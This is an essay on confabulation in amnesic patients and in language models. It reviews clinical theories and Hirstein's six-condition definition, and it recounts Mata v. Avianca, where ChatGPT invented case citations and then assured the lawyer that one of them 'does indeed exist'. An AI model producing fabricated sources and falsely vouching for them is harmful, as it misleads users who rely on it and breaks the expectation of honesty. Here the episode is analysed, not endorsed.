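# The epistemology of confabulation in people and language models

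## What is confabulation, and why is the word used of machines?

Someone confabulates when they sincerely claim something without adequate grounds and do not realise that they lack them. Neurologists first used the word for patients with memory disorders who describe events that never took place. Psychologists and philosophers later extended it to other claims, such as the reasons people invent for their own actions and paralysed patients' insistence that they can move. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence have applied it to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, when these produce detailed, confident statements about things that do not exist. Scholars dispute the exact definition and whether the word fits machines at all.

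### A patient and a chatbot

In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 2009 collection on confabulation, the philosopher William Hirstein gives the example of a man who is asked what he did yesterday and replies, "I was at the office, doing the year-end inventory," though he retired twenty years ago. Documented patients come close to this. *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* (Kopelman, 2023) describes C, a 61-year-old man with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe loss of memory that follows a lack of vitamin B1, often after years of heavy drinking. When C had been in a London hospital for about ten weeks, he said he had been there for two days. He also said he had worked the year before as an aircraft technician, a job he had held thirty years earlier. His intelligence was fairly well preserved, with a score of 90 on a standard test, compared with an estimated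 101 before the illness.

Researchers mostly agree that such patients are not lying. The psychologist Morris Moscovitch, in *Confabulation*, calls confabulation "honest lying" because the patient does not intend to deceive and does not know that the story is false. Correcting the patient tends to have little effect. Boing Boing's *Confabulation and brain fictions* (2006) reprints a passage from an earlier book by Hirstein in which a man who has spent three months in hospital gives his neurologist a long account of a weekend conference in New York. When told that he is mistaken, he says that he will have to check with his wife, and loses interest.

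A New York lawsuit provides an example of the machine counterpart. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury, and Avianca replied that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. On March 1, 2023, Mata's lawyers answered with a filing that cited and quoted earlier decisions. Six decisions that the lawyers put before the court did not exist. In *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, Judge P. Kevin Castel (2023) imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm and explained what had happened. Steven Schwartz, who did the research, had limited access to federal cases through his firm's database, so he used ChatGPT, which he took for a "super search engine". He first asked it to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. ChatGPT returned general remarks and a conclusion in his favour but cited no cases. His later prompts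 included "show me specific holdings in federal cases" and "show me more cases", and Castel wrote that "the chatbot complied by making them up".

One of the six, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, has a panel of three real judges, one of whom sits on a different court. Its docket number belongs to another case. It begins as a suit over one man's death and becomes the complaint of a different man, bumped from an overbooked flight out of Bangkok. *Varghese* in turn cites *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, at volume 516 of the Federal Reporter. There is a real *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, but it is a Supreme Court decision on another question, and it stands in volume 516 of another series. When Schwartz eventually typed in a question about whether *Varghese* was a real case, the reply was that it "does indeed exist" and that he could find it on two standard legal databases. (Castel's finding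 of bad faith concerned the lawyers, and he put much weight on their having stood by the decisions after the airline and the court had questioned them.)

C's account of a year with the aircraft and Schwartz's precedents were both given in answer to questions, and both are specific where a vague reply or an "I don't know" would have been safer. Much of the material is real but out of place. C had been an aircraft technician, and there is a *Zicherman* case about an airline. Moscovitch observes the same of patients in general, whose stories draw mostly on things they have done, thought or recently seen.

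Either kind of invention is also hard to detect without checking it against outside facts. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* (Dalla Barba and La Corte, 2015) describes a patient, MG, who was waiting for a brain scan. He told the radiologist that he had only come to the hospital with a friend, whose neurologist had noticed that MG had problems too and sent him for a scan. There was no friend, but the radiologist suspected nothing. In studies the paper cites, bizarre or fantastic stories made up less than 5 per cent of confabulations. *Varghese* was less convincing than MG's story, and Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish", but the clerk of the appeals court settled the matter by confirming that the decision was not authentic.

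The two cases also clearly differ. C had a disease, while ChatGPT was undamaged and working much as its makers had built it to. C had a past of his own, which his stories rearranged. Almost everyone who studies such patients thinks they believe what they say, but it is far from obvious that ChatGPT believed anything about *Varghese* or was even making a claim. Comparing the cases further requires some vocabulary from epistemology, the branch of philosophy that deals with knowledge.

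### Belief, grounds and assertion

To believe something is to take it to be true. Some philosophers hold that a belief is a representation inside the believer, while others hold that it is a pattern in how the believer acts and speaks. The choice between these views matters a great deal when we ask whether a machine has beliefs.

Besides being true or false, a belief may or may not have grounds. Its grounds are whatever it rests on that makes it likely to be true, such as evidence, a memory left by the event itself, or a reliable process like good eyesight in daylight. Grounds may be second-hand. Peter LoDuca, who signed the *Mata* filing without reading the cases in it, relied on Schwartz, his colleague of more than twenty-five years. The word of a trusted colleague is normally a decent ground. But Schwartz had trusted ChatGPT, and nothing further supported six of the decisions, because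 no court had ever issued them.

Philosophers call a belief justified when it has adequate grounds. In *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, Bernecker (2017) uses "justification" for whatever distinguishes knowledge from a belief that merely happens to be true, and he counts reliability as one kind of justification.

Most epistemologists accept fallibilism, the view that a justified belief may be false. A traveller who reads the timetable on the platform has good grounds for expecting the 9:15, even on a morning when the railway has cancelled it. A belief may also be true without being justified, which matters more for confabulation. Bernecker takes from two earlier writers the example of an imagined patient who has no access to the facts of his own life but happens to give the right number when a doctor asks his age. He believes his answer and it is true, but nothing connects it with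 his actual age. He does not know that he is guessing, and he might as easily give a different number tomorrow. Hirstein gives a similar case of a Korsakoff patient who correctly says that it is Tuesday after getting the day wrong the previous four times.

A false claim and a groundless claim are different, though many claims are both. The *Mata* record shows why this matters for machines. Schwartz testified that he had authenticated two of the cases ChatGPT gave him. Those two citations were accurate at least in that the cases existed, but this doesn't show whether they were better grounded than *Varghese* or only correct by luck. Answering that would require knowing something about how the program produced them.

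Asserting something, unlike merely believing it, means putting it forward as true and answering for it, so a listener who asks "how do you know?" is entitled to a reply. LoDuca made a formal assertion when he signed a declaration, on penalty of perjury, that the contents of the filing were true. An actor who speaks the same words on a stage asserts nothing. Hirstein encountered this distinction when he considered defining confabulation as false speech with no intent to deceive. That definition would include jokes, irony and storytelling, which nobody thinks of as confabulation. It is an open question whether a chatbot's sentences are more like LoDuca's or the actor's, and we can't tell from their grammar.

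### Invented memories and invented reasons

In the early 1900s, the German neurologists Bonhoeffer, Pick and Wernicke introduced the technical term "Konfabulationen" for the false memories of patients with what was later called Korsakoff's amnesia. The Latin root means only to talk with someone, but Hirstein thinks the neurologists probably had fables in mind. The word's meaning gradually shifted, and by 1965 the American neurologist Norman Geschwind was applying it to a confused patient who misnamed objects he was holding, an error that had little to do with memory.

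The word "confabulation" has been extended from invented memories to invented reasons. The two need separate treatment because an invented memory is a claim about what happened, while an invented reason is a claim about why one did something. Hirstein describes patients whose arm moves because a doctor is electrically stimulating the brain. When asked why it moved, a patient may say she felt like stretching it. People acting on a hypnotist's suggestion sometimes give a reason of their own for the act, and psychologists have since found ways to draw invented reasons from people with no disorder. Experimenters can also provoke false memory reports in healthy people.

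The two need different grounds. A memory of yesterday should come from what happened yesterday, while a reason for moving one's arm should have some connection with what actually moved it. They also differ in how easy they are to detect. A hospital record will show that C was not at work last year, but a wish to stretch is so ordinary that only somebody who knew about the electrode would doubt it. Everyday cases of this sort may involve no illness, so *Stranger than Fiction*, a paper on the costs and benefits of everyday confabulation, identifies them by the epistemic features of the claims people make. Language models give occasion for both kinds, since a user can ask a chatbot for a court decision and can also ask why it gave the answer it did.

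Engineers usually call a language model's false or unsupported statements "hallucinations". Roscoe (2025) points out in *Contrasting AI and Human Hallucinations* that the word fits poorly, because a hallucination is a perception of something that is not there and a language model has no senses. Roscoe mentions confabulation among several other terms that writers could borrow from psychology. The term is attractive because it describes faulty claims, and a chatbot produces claims, or things that look like them. It also carries assumptions about sincerity and belief that "error" would not.

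### How a language model produces text

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the network assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

Training begins with an enormous collection of text. At each position in a passage, a program takes the probability *p* that the network gave to the token that comes next and computes a penalty of −log *p*. With natural logarithms, the penalty is zero if the network gave that token a probability of 1, about 0.7 if it gave one half, and about 4.6 if it gave one in a hundred. The program then shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats the process on more text. After very many such steps, the network predicts well.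 To do so it has to learn grammar, style and many facts, because the next word in an encyclopaedia often depends on a fact. But these facts are spread through the parameters along with everything else, and the network contains no list of court decisions that the program could look up.

To write, the program runs the network on the text so far, picks one token at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the network again. The probability of a whole passage is then the product of the probabilities at each step:

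P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Engineers call this picking "sampling". A setting called temperature controls how strongly the program favours the most likely tokens. When the temperature is near zero, the program nearly always picks the most likely token, and at higher temperatures the text varies more between runs.

Suppose the text so far is the name of an airline case followed by "925 F.3d", the volume and series of a law report. A page number normally comes next, so a well-trained network will put most of its probability on numbers. If the training text cited the case often, the network may put nearly all of the probability on one number. If the case does not exist, no number is right, but the probabilities still add up to one and the program still picks something. "I don't know" is also just a string of tokens, and the program produces it only if the network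 makes it likely at that point.

A network with this training alone is good at continuing documents, but it might continue a question with more questions. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further, typically starting with example conversations that show how an assistant should reply. Then people compare or grade the model's answers, and the developers adjust the parameters so that the kinds of answer people prefer become more likely. Roscoe describes this stage as fine-tuning through human feedback to satisfy "user intent". Many developers now also reward correct answers that a computer can check, such as solutions to mathematical problems or working code. The model still produces text one token at a time, but the further training has changed which continuations are likely.

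Schwartz thought of ChatGPT as a search engine. That was wrong in early 2023, when ChatGPT by default worked from its parameters and the text of the conversation, but it is less wrong for many assistants now. Developers can connect a model to a search engine, a database or a calculator. The model produces a request in a fixed format, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the text from which the model continues. With a database of case law connected, that text could include a real decision before the model began its answer. The model's wording would still come from sampling and could still misreport the decision. But the decision would be a possible ground for the claim, and a lawyer could open and read it.

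C's aircraft year came from a damaged memory, but *Varghese* came from a procedure that had not broken down and that produces true and false sentences in the same way, one token at a time. The results look much alike, and using the same word for both makes it easy to think that the failures behind them are alike too. Whether they are depends on what in the machine could fail as C did: whether it made a claim, whether it believed the claim, what the claim rested on, and whether there was anything it failed to notice.

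## What goes wrong when a patient confabulates a memory?

Amnesia alone does not explain why C described an old year with the aircraft in place of the recent one he had forgotten. Some severely amnesic patients never confabulate, and some who confabulate every day can still take in new information. Researchers disagree about what else goes wrong.

### Acting on a story

Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod (1996), in *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*, describe a 58-year-old woman who became amnesic after an aneurysm, a bulge in a brain artery, burst. She did not think she was in a hospital. She said she had several rooms there, explained how she had arranged them, and would step into another patient's room and call it her living room. She walked out of a test session because she had to watch her children playing on the terrace. One morning she packed her suitcase and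 said goodbye to a nurse, saying that nobody had fed her little boy yet. Her children were all adults, and hearing this regularly upset her. Yet when the examiners taught her a list of words and later asked her to recall it, she produced no false words. She was usually astonished to hear that there had been a list.

A 42-year-old woman in the same study, who had been hit by a car, showed almost the opposite pattern. She knew where she was, managed her daily life and never confabulated in conversation. But in the word-list test she produced 37 words that were not on the list, while healthy people average about one. Most of her false words in such tests came from other tests, some taken days earlier.

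Neurologists have long suspected that provoked and spontaneous confabulation are different. Provoked confabulations come in reply to a question or test, while spontaneous ones come without prompting. According to the review *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*, Bonhoeffer separated dreamlike, spontaneous confabulation from a "confabulation of embarrassment" in 1901, and Kopelman later revised these terms to the ones now used. Several researchers thought spontaneous confabulation was simply the more severe form.

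Schnider and colleagues studied 16 patients with severe amnesia to test whether spontaneous and provoked confabulation differ only in severity. Because an examiner can never be sure that a remark was unprompted, they counted patients as spontaneous confabulators only if they had acted on a confabulation. For example, a patient who talked of giving a speech to parliament qualified only if he acted on it, such as by packing a suitcase. Six patients qualified. They did no worse than the other ten on provoked confabulation, measured by the number of false words in the list test. Two of the six were within the normal range, and three of the five patients with the most false words had never acted on a confabulation. So neither kind is a more severe form of the other.

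*Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* (Belli, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2020) describes A.G., an office worker in his fifties with Alzheimer's disease, who told his doctors that his wife gave him sleeping pills every night so that she could see a lover. He was also certain that his sister was stealing from his house. These stories sound like delusions, but Belli and colleagues judged them to be confabulations because he was worried rather than jealous or angry and the stories had some basis in fact. Yet he gave no confabulated answers to 165 questions designed to draw them out. Spontaneous and provoked confabulations often occur together, however. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* (Triviño, Ródenas and colleagues, 2017) started with 24 patients who confabulated spontaneously, and all but two also gave confabulated answers in a structured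 interview.

In *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, Schnider (2013) replaces the pair with four kinds. Intrusions are false items that people produce in memory tests. Momentary confabulations are false statements in conversation or in reply to questions, such as C's aircraft year and MG's friend at the hospital. Clinicians report this kind most often. Fantastic confabulations are completely implausible and occur in severe confusion, dementia or psychosis. In behaviourally spontaneous confabulation, patients are amnesic and disoriented and act on what they say, as the woman with the suitcase did. Schnider treats this last kind as a special form of momentary confabulation with its own cause. Much of the disagreement below arises because theorists are explaining different kinds of confabulation.

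### Do patients fill gaps?

The popular explanation is that patients notice a gap in their memory and cover it to avoid embarrassment. The American Psychiatric Association's 1994 diagnostic manual defined confabulation as the recitation of imaginary events to fill gaps in memory. If that is right, patients should fill whatever gaps they encounter.

Schnider and colleagues tested for gap-filling with 15 questions about things that do not exist, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?", "Where is Premont?" and "What is a water-cove?". They mixed these with 15 questions about real people, places and words. Healthy controls answered 0.8 of the fake questions on average, the spontaneous confabulators 3.2 and the other amnesic patients 1.1. The differences were not statistically significant, and nine of the fifteen patients who took the test answered no fake questions. Patients with more false words in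 the list test did not answer significantly more fake questions either. But only five spontaneous confabulators took part, and two of those answered more fake questions than any control did. The result counts against gap-filling as the general mechanism, but it may still occur in particular patients.

Better evidence comes from questions about the patient's own life that nobody could answer. Dalla Barba and La Corte report that confabulating patients, like healthy people, normally say "I don't know" when someone asks what they did on March 13, 1985, or who was president of Mexico in 1975. A.G. answered "I don't know" to all thirty questions of this type, and so did A.R., a 77-year-old woman whom Belli and colleagues also describe. A.R. told her doctors about journeys around the world that she had never made, and had explanations for why there were no photographs. But in 2009 Dalla Barba and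 a colleague described a patient who did supply memories for dates like these, and called the condition "confabulatory hypermnesia".

These answers show that confabulators can recognise when they don't know something and say so, which makes it hard to see them as people who will say anything rather than admit ignorance. Their errors are more selective. A question about yesterday brings to mind something that feels like an answer, which a question about a random date in 1985 does not do.

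Among the 16 patients of Schnider and colleagues, those who produced more provoked confabulations, in the form of false words, also tended to recall more correct words after a delay (a correlation of 0.76, where 1 would be a perfect match) and to do better at listing words quickly. The researchers suggest that these patients search their poor memories widely, which recovers more correct items but also more wrong ones. The review *Confabulations (II)* calls gap-filling models outdated. Schnider is less dismissive and thinks embarrassment accounts for some momentary confabulations, though not for the ones patients act on.

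### Failures of checking

Some answers come to mind automatically, but others take effort to remember. Someone who wants to know what they did last Tuesday may have to recall which week it was, think of a likely activity, and then check whether the memory that comes to mind belongs to that day. Moscovitch and his colleagues call this effortful process strategic retrieval. On their account, damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes just above the eye sockets, disrupts this process. Memories then come to mind only by association, and the patient accepts the first one. Burgess and Shallice proposed a similar account.

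In a later version, from Gilboa, Moscovitch and others, memories are checked twice. The first check happens very early, before the person is aware of anything. It assesses how relevant the memory is and generates a "feeling of rightness". The second is deliberate verification. A fault in the first check would explain why confabulators are so sure of themselves, since a false memory would feel correct and give them no reason to look further.

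In the Swiss study of 1996, the six spontaneous confabulators did no worse than the other ten amnesic patients on tests of executive functions, such as planning, fluency and resistance to distraction. Dalla Barba and La Corte conclude from several studies that executive failure is neither necessary nor sufficient for confabulation. This is a serious problem for theories that blame a failure of late, effortful verification, because if deliberate control were at fault, confabulators should do badly on these tests. It is less of a problem for theories that blame a faulty feeling of rightness, because a patient could plan a route well and still have false memories that feel right.

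Dalla Barba and La Corte also object to monitoring theories on principle. They argue that a process that sorts true memories from false ones would have to be a homunculus, a little person inside the brain who already knew which were true. That seems too strong, because a checking process could instead rely on signs that usually go with truth, such as how well a memory fits with others. It would then make mistakes when those signs were misleading. But the objection does show that a monitoring theory needs to explain what the signs are and how the brain uses them.

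Marcia Johnson's theory concerns a narrower check, which she calls source monitoring. People normally work out whether a memory came from an event, a dream or something a friend said. When this fails, they may mistake an imagined event for a real one. Confabulating patients sometimes recall things they have only talked about as though they had lived through them. However, when Johnson and two colleagues compared a confabulating patient with patients who had frontal damage but did not confabulate, the confabulating patient was no worse than the others at telling real events from imagined ones; all did poorly. They concluded that poor source monitoring may accompany confabulation but cannot be its only cause.

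### The reality filter

Schnider's own theory began with the patients who act on their confabulations. The woman who went to feed her little boy had once had a little boy to feed. Her memory was real, but she had no sense that it no longer applied. Schnider and colleagues designed a test for that sense.

In the basic form of the test, a patient watches 120 pictures on a screen, each for two seconds, and says whether each one has already appeared in the series. Eight pictures appear six times each and the other 72 once, making 40 repetitions. On average, about twenty pictures separate successive showings of a repeated picture, too many to hold in short-term memory. All the amnesic patients did far better than chance, and several, including some spontaneous confabulators, scored in the normal range on tests of this kind. The patients were storing new information, so on this material at least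 they had no memory gap to fill.

An hour later the patients did the task again, with eight different pictures from the earlier run now serving as the repeated ones. The examiner told them to forget the earlier run and to report only repetitions within the present one. Familiarity was now misleading, since a picture could look familiar because the patient had seen it an hour ago. The researchers calculated

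(false alarms ÷ hits in the later run) − (false alarms ÷ hits in the earlier run)

where a hit is a repetition correctly spotted and a false alarm is a "yes" to a picture that has not yet appeared in that run. Suppose a patient has 36 hits and 2 false alarms, and an hour later 30 hits and 12 false alarms. The score is 12/30 − 2/36, or about 0.34. A patient whose performance does not change scores zero.

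All five spontaneous confabulators who took this test scored higher than every other amnesic patient and every healthy control. The sixth was no longer available, but she had failed an older test of which words she had learned first. The amnesic patients who did not act on confabulations did no worse than the healthy controls. The score was not significantly related to the number of false words in the list test. The separation is striking for a study with so few patients, and it distinguishes spontaneous confabulation from other kinds.

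Schnider built a step-by-step account from this and later work. When something triggers a memory that does not concern the present, the rear inner part of the orbitofrontal cortex produces a signal 200 to 300 milliseconds later. This signal briefly holds back the widespread brain activity that memories of current matters set off. The person recognises what the memory is only at 400 to 600 milliseconds, and the brain then stores it again, either as something real or as a mere thought. Confabulating patients lack the signal, so they treat every memory as current. A lawyer with brain inflammation, for example, searches the ward for her files because she believes the court is expecting her. The patient's brain also stores these thoughts as real, which may lead to more false memories later.

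Several later findings support the account. When patients regained the ability to do the picture task, they stopped confabulating and knew where they were again. Healthy people doing the later run show activity in the part of the orbitofrontal cortex where the patients' damage overlaps most. The patients also have trouble abandoning expectations that have stopped coming true. In one experiment, they learned as readily as other amnesic patients to predict which of two faces would carry a target on its nose, but were slower to switch when the target moved to the other face. Schnider thinks the brain uses the same signal to mark that an expected outcome has not arrived and that a memory does not concern the present.

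Dalla Barba and La Corte doubt that anyone could verify a memory such as "Last night I had dinner at the restaurant" within 300 milliseconds. Schnider's filter checks only whether the memory concerns the present, but he says it does this before the person recognises the content, and it is still unclear how a brain could do that. They also object that the experiments cover minutes, while patients confabulate about events from years ago. Patients recover on the task and on the ward in parallel, which partly answers this objection. Schnider himself reports other difficulties. The task may not predict confabulation well when researchers select patients by a single disease instead of matching them for the severity of their amnesia. Most people with the typical damage never develop lasting confusion about reality. Only a fairly small proportion of patients with momentary confabulations have a faulty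 filter, so the theory leaves most confabulation unexplained.

### Habits taken for events

Dalla Barba's theory has a wider scope. Dalla Barba and La Corte point out that patients confabulate about the present and the future as well as the past, and that they mostly describe routine events. They quote a 67-year-old woman with Korsakoff's syndrome who told a doctor that her illness had begun with a sore throat, that she couldn't go to school, and that her mother had called the doctor.

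Dalla Barba and La Corte propose that events leave traces in the brain that carry no date and nothing to mark them as memories. Single events leave fragile traces, and habits leave stable ones. Temporal consciousness, their term for the ability to experience something as part of one's own past, present or future, normally works on the fragile traces and yields particular events, such as last night's dinner. In confabulators those traces are lost or out of reach, so temporal consciousness works on the stable ones, and the patient experiences dinner at home "as usual" as last night's dinner. This would also explain the replies about March 13, 1985, though Dalla Barba and La Corte do not draw the connection, because a question about yesterday calls up a routine more readily than a bare date does. In an experiment they cite, patients saw some items once and others four times. Confabulators tended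 to judge that they had seen the repeated items only once, but amnesic patients who did not confabulate did not make this mistake.

Dalla Barba and La Corte locate temporal consciousness in the hippocampus, a structure deep in each temporal lobe that people need to form new memories of events. They predict that someone who has completely lost both hippocampi will be amnesic but will not confabulate, because confabulation requires temporal consciousness. The findings in *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues, 2018) partly fit this prediction. In one study reviewed there, patients with damage low in the middle of the frontal lobes, an area associated with confabulation, described single moments from their past in as much detail as healthy people did, while patients with damage around the hippocampus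 could not.

Schnider rejects the prediction and says that extensive hippocampal damage does not protect against confabulation. Dalla Barba and La Corte reply that the patients in question still had some working hippocampus. The dispute is now about what counts as complete destruction, which a brain scan may not settle. The theory's emphasis on habits is also open to question. A.R. gave five confabulated answers on Dalla Barba's own battery of questions, and only two of them described habits. Two of the five concerned public facts, although the theory puts the fault in personal memory. MG's story about a neurologically ill friend did not describe a habit either. Dalla Barba and La Corte suggest that when no habit fits, a damaged hippocampus may supply the best available explanation of the patient's situation. That may be true, but it stretches the theory to cover almost any plausible story.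 They do say what would refute the theory, such as a patient who confabulates about the past but not about the future.

Schnider regards the idea of displaced memories as compatible with his filter theory, at least for patients who act on their confabulations. Both theories describe the woman with the suitcase as drawing on real experience and attaching it to the wrong time.

### Wishes

Aikaterini Fotopoulou and her colleagues found that patients' confabulations tend to be more pleasant than the truth. They proposed that motives bias what an amnesic person recalls towards a better version of their circumstances. Another group has reported a similar bias in what confabulating patients falsely recall and recognise. Accurate memories and some checking presumably limit the effect of wishes on recall in healthy people, but limit it less in amnesic patients.

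Not every confabulation is pleasant, however. Dalla Barba has reported dark ones, and A.G.'s stories about his wife and sister can hardly have comforted him. Patients who act on their confabulations mostly leave for work or family duties. In *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, Liverani, Manuel and colleagues (2016) tested whether pleasantness affects the filter itself. Nineteen healthy people did the two-run picture task with neutral and pleasant photographs while electrodes recorded their brain activity. The electrical sign of the filter appeared to the same degree for both. In the later run, people correctly rejected about 96 per cent of the pleasant pictures on first appearance and about 97 per cent of the neutral ones. This is evidence that the filter does not depend on how pleasant a memory is. It is little evidence about wishes, because finding a stranger's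 photograph of a landscape pleasant is different from wishing something were true. Motives may well influence which false memory a patient has without explaining why the patient accepts it.

### A treatment and what it suggests

A short course of systematic correction seems to help confabulating patients, even though relatives who contradict them usually get nowhere. Triviño and colleagues treated patients at a hospital in Granada who had been confabulating for at least three months after a brain injury, with no sign of improvement. Ten patients had nine sessions over three weeks, and ten others waited three weeks without treatment. In each session the patient studied twelve items, such as pictures, news stories or personal photographs, and tried to recall them immediately and again ten minutes later. The therapist then went through every error and showed the original item again, so that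 the patient had no grounds to dispute the correction. She also told patients to think before answering, since "not answering is better than guessing".

The patients took the same set of tests, without feedback and with items that the treatment had not used, before and after the three weeks. Their average scores were:

| | Treated, before | Treated, after | Waiting, before | Waiting, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
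| Confabulations | 30.0 | 8.1 | 29.9 | 35.5 |
| Correct answers | 22.0 | 42.6 | 20.9 | 22.0 |
| No answer | 26.3 | 22.3 | 29.5 | 19.2 |

Treated patients left no more questions unanswered than before, so their improvement did not come from keeping quiet. Five of the waiting patients later had the treatment, and their confabulations fell to an average of 11. Relatives and therapists reported that all ten patients in the treated group acted on confabulations before treatment, nearly all daily, and that only one still did so occasionally afterwards.

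The trial was small, and the researchers did not assign patients at random. For part of the trial, they put people from the city in the waiting group and people from elsewhere in the treated group. The therapist knew who was in which group. The waiting patients had no alternative therapy, so some of the benefit could have come from regular attention. The researchers followed up only five patients, three to eighteen months later. Even so, the waiting group got worse over the same three weeks, which makes spontaneous recovery an unlikely explanation.

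Triviño and colleagues argue that the patients had kept the ability to check their memories but weren't using it, because nine sessions could hardly have rebuilt an ability that the injuries had destroyed. They borrow from Shallice the idea that deliberate checking starts only when rival answers could cause a mistake, when the person is uncertain, or when a task demands constant watchfulness. A confabulating patient settles on one memory at once, with no rival and no doubt, so nothing triggers the checking. On this view the fault occurs early, at the stage where Schnider's filter and the feeling of rightness are also supposed to operate, and the therapist's corrections supply the missing doubt.

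The treatment also trained attention during learning, so better learning might account for some of the gain. But standard memory tests suggest that the patients improved mainly by getting better at rejecting false memories. Across the fifteen patients who had the treatment, free recall of a word list after a long delay barely changed, from 1.9 words to 2.1, while false words in free recall fell from about 12 to about 5.

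They had also become more aware that their memories were poor. This awareness cannot be enough to stop confabulation by itself, since A.G. complained of his failing memory from the start and still confabulated for years. A person can know that their memory is unreliable and still not doubt a particular thing they seem to remember. The treated patients in Granada did begin to doubt particular memories, and they had little certainty about the few confabulations they still produced.

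## Is a confabulation defined by falsehood, by poor grounds or by its cause?

Schnider, Dalla Barba and their rivals disagree about the cause of confabulation partly because they have different patients in mind. A definition should settle which cases belong together, but Bortolotti and Cox (2009), in *'Faultless' ignorance*, give reasons why defining confabulation by the brain damage responsible is unlikely to work. Healthy people confabulate too, the impairments that lead to confabulation probably have different bases in the brain, and no single theory explains how it arises. They see the appeal of defining it by surface features instead, since anyone could apply that definition without knowing the mechanism. The most obvious such feature is that confabulations are usually false.

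### False memories

Most definitions in the clinical literature define confabulation by its falsehood. Bernecker quotes five, including Fotopoulou's, which says that confabulations are false memories that people produce "without conscious knowledge of their falsehood". The others differ in wording, but the usual idea is that someone says something false without meaning to deceive.

Hirstein says that the traditional definition has three parts, that a confabulation is false, that it is a report, and that it is about a memory. He finds fault with all three. Researchers have applied the word to people who made no verbal report. In one study, doctors temporarily disabled one half of each patient's brain, touched one hand with a fabric, and had the patient point with the other hand to a matching sample. In another, patients who were drawing designs from memory added features that the originals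 lacked. The restriction to memory is also a problem, because even patients with Korsakoff's syndrome make up many of their stories on the spot. It also excludes paralysed patients who insist that they can move.

The objection to defining confabulation by falsehood matters most here. A Korsakoff patient who says it is Tuesday is still confabulating if he happens to be right. Otherwise, whether he was confabulating would depend on the day of the week and not on anything about him. Philosophers call a confabulated claim that is true by luck a veridical confabulation. Bernecker imagines a hypochondriac who seems to remember having had thyroid cancer, with little or no evidence, and who did in fact have a cancer that no doctor detected. Murray and Finocchiaro, in *These Confabulations Are Guaranteed to Improve Your Marriage!*, use Capgras syndrome, in which patients believe that an impostor has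 replaced someone close to them. A patient who says this of his son is confabulating even if the person in front of him really is an impostor, because he has no evidence of it.

These examples may look contrived. Sarah Robins, a philosopher of memory whose account appears below, accepts that veridical confabulation is possible but allows that nobody may ever have produced one. That is plausible for a detailed story about a whole event, but less so for short answers, since a pure guess at the day of the week is right one time in seven. Falsehood is therefore a sign of the fault rather than the fault itself. In practice, clinicians can still treat it as the main sign of confabulation, because it is usually how they notice that a patient is confabulating.

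An honest false belief is not necessarily a confabulation. The traveller who expects the cancelled 9:15 is honestly mistaken, but nobody would call her a confabulator. Some psychologists also hold that all memories are false to some degree, because people reconstruct them each time they recall them. If so, falsehood cannot distinguish confabulation from remembering. Bernecker, however, thinks that a genuine memory has to be true.

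### Hirstein's six conditions

In his book *Brain Fiction* (2005), Hirstein replaced falsehood with poor grounds. He repeats the definition in *Introduction*. If *p* stands for any claim, a person confabulates that *p* if and only if:

1. she claims that *p*;
2. she believes that *p*;
3. her thought that *p* is ill-grounded;
4. she does not know that it is ill-grounded;
5. she should know that it is ill-grounded;
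6. she is confident that *p*.

Claiming includes pointing and drawing as well as speaking. The second condition requires the confabulator to be sincere, which excludes liars. The third and fourth match the two phases in Hirstein's theory of what goes wrong. First, damage to memory or perception produces a bad answer. Then the brain's executive processes, which should check the answer, fail to reject it. In *Confabulation and delusion*, a review of the book, Langdon calls these a knowledge error and a checking error. On this theory, many patients with damage to the hippocampus have only the first problem and freely admit that they can't remember. Patients with Anton's syndrome have both, since they are at least partly blind but insist that they can see. The fifth condition is that the person would not make the claim if her checking worked properly, and the sixth is the serene certainty that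 many doctors have noticed.

The definition fits the cases so far well. C, the former aircraft technician, meets all six conditions, and so does the man who gets Tuesday right. An actor fails the first condition, and the traveller fails the third. A.G., the office worker with Alzheimer's disease, meets the fourth even though he complained about his memory, because he did not know that his story about his wife had no basis.

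The sixth condition, confidence, is less secure. Confidence seems typical of confabulation but not essential to it. The researchers in Granada kept counting confabulations that their treated patients were no longer sure of, and it would be odd to say that a patient's false memory of breakfast stopped being a confabulation when she became unsure of it.

Bortolotti and Cox argue that existing definitions like Hirstein's do not give sufficient conditions for confabulation. A gambler who announces that red is bound to come up after six blacks believes what he says, has no grounds for it, does not realise this, ought to, and is confident. He meets all six of Hirstein's conditions, but psychologists would ordinarily say he is reasoning badly about chance, not confabulating. Perhaps confabulation also requires inventing a particular fact or reason when one has none, which is not among Hirstein's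 conditions.

Even so, the list is the most useful definition for comparing people with machines, because it separates conditions that normally occur together in a human speaker. A language model might meet only some of them, so later sections consider each condition separately.

### Ignorance without fault

Bernecker thinks the fourth condition is too weak. Suppose a woman has a correct hunch that her memory of a dinner is invented. A hunch is not knowledge, so she does not know that the memory is ill-grounded and still meets the condition, even though she has some awareness of the problem. Bernecker proposes instead that a confabulator must not "(justifiedly) believe" that her thought is ill-grounded. This excludes the woman only if "justifiedly" is dropped, because her hunch is not justified.

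The fifth condition has caused more argument. Bortolotti and Cox discuss an experiment in which Rahmanovic and colleagues hypnotised people, suggested to them that their non-dominant arm belonged to someone else, and told them to forget having heard the suggestion. The participants then had to pick up objects from a tray beside that arm. Those who used the other arm gave reasons, for example that the nearer one was stuck or paralysed. When the experimenters asked what they would say if a doctor examined the arm and found that it was normal and their own, some replied that the doctor would be wrong.

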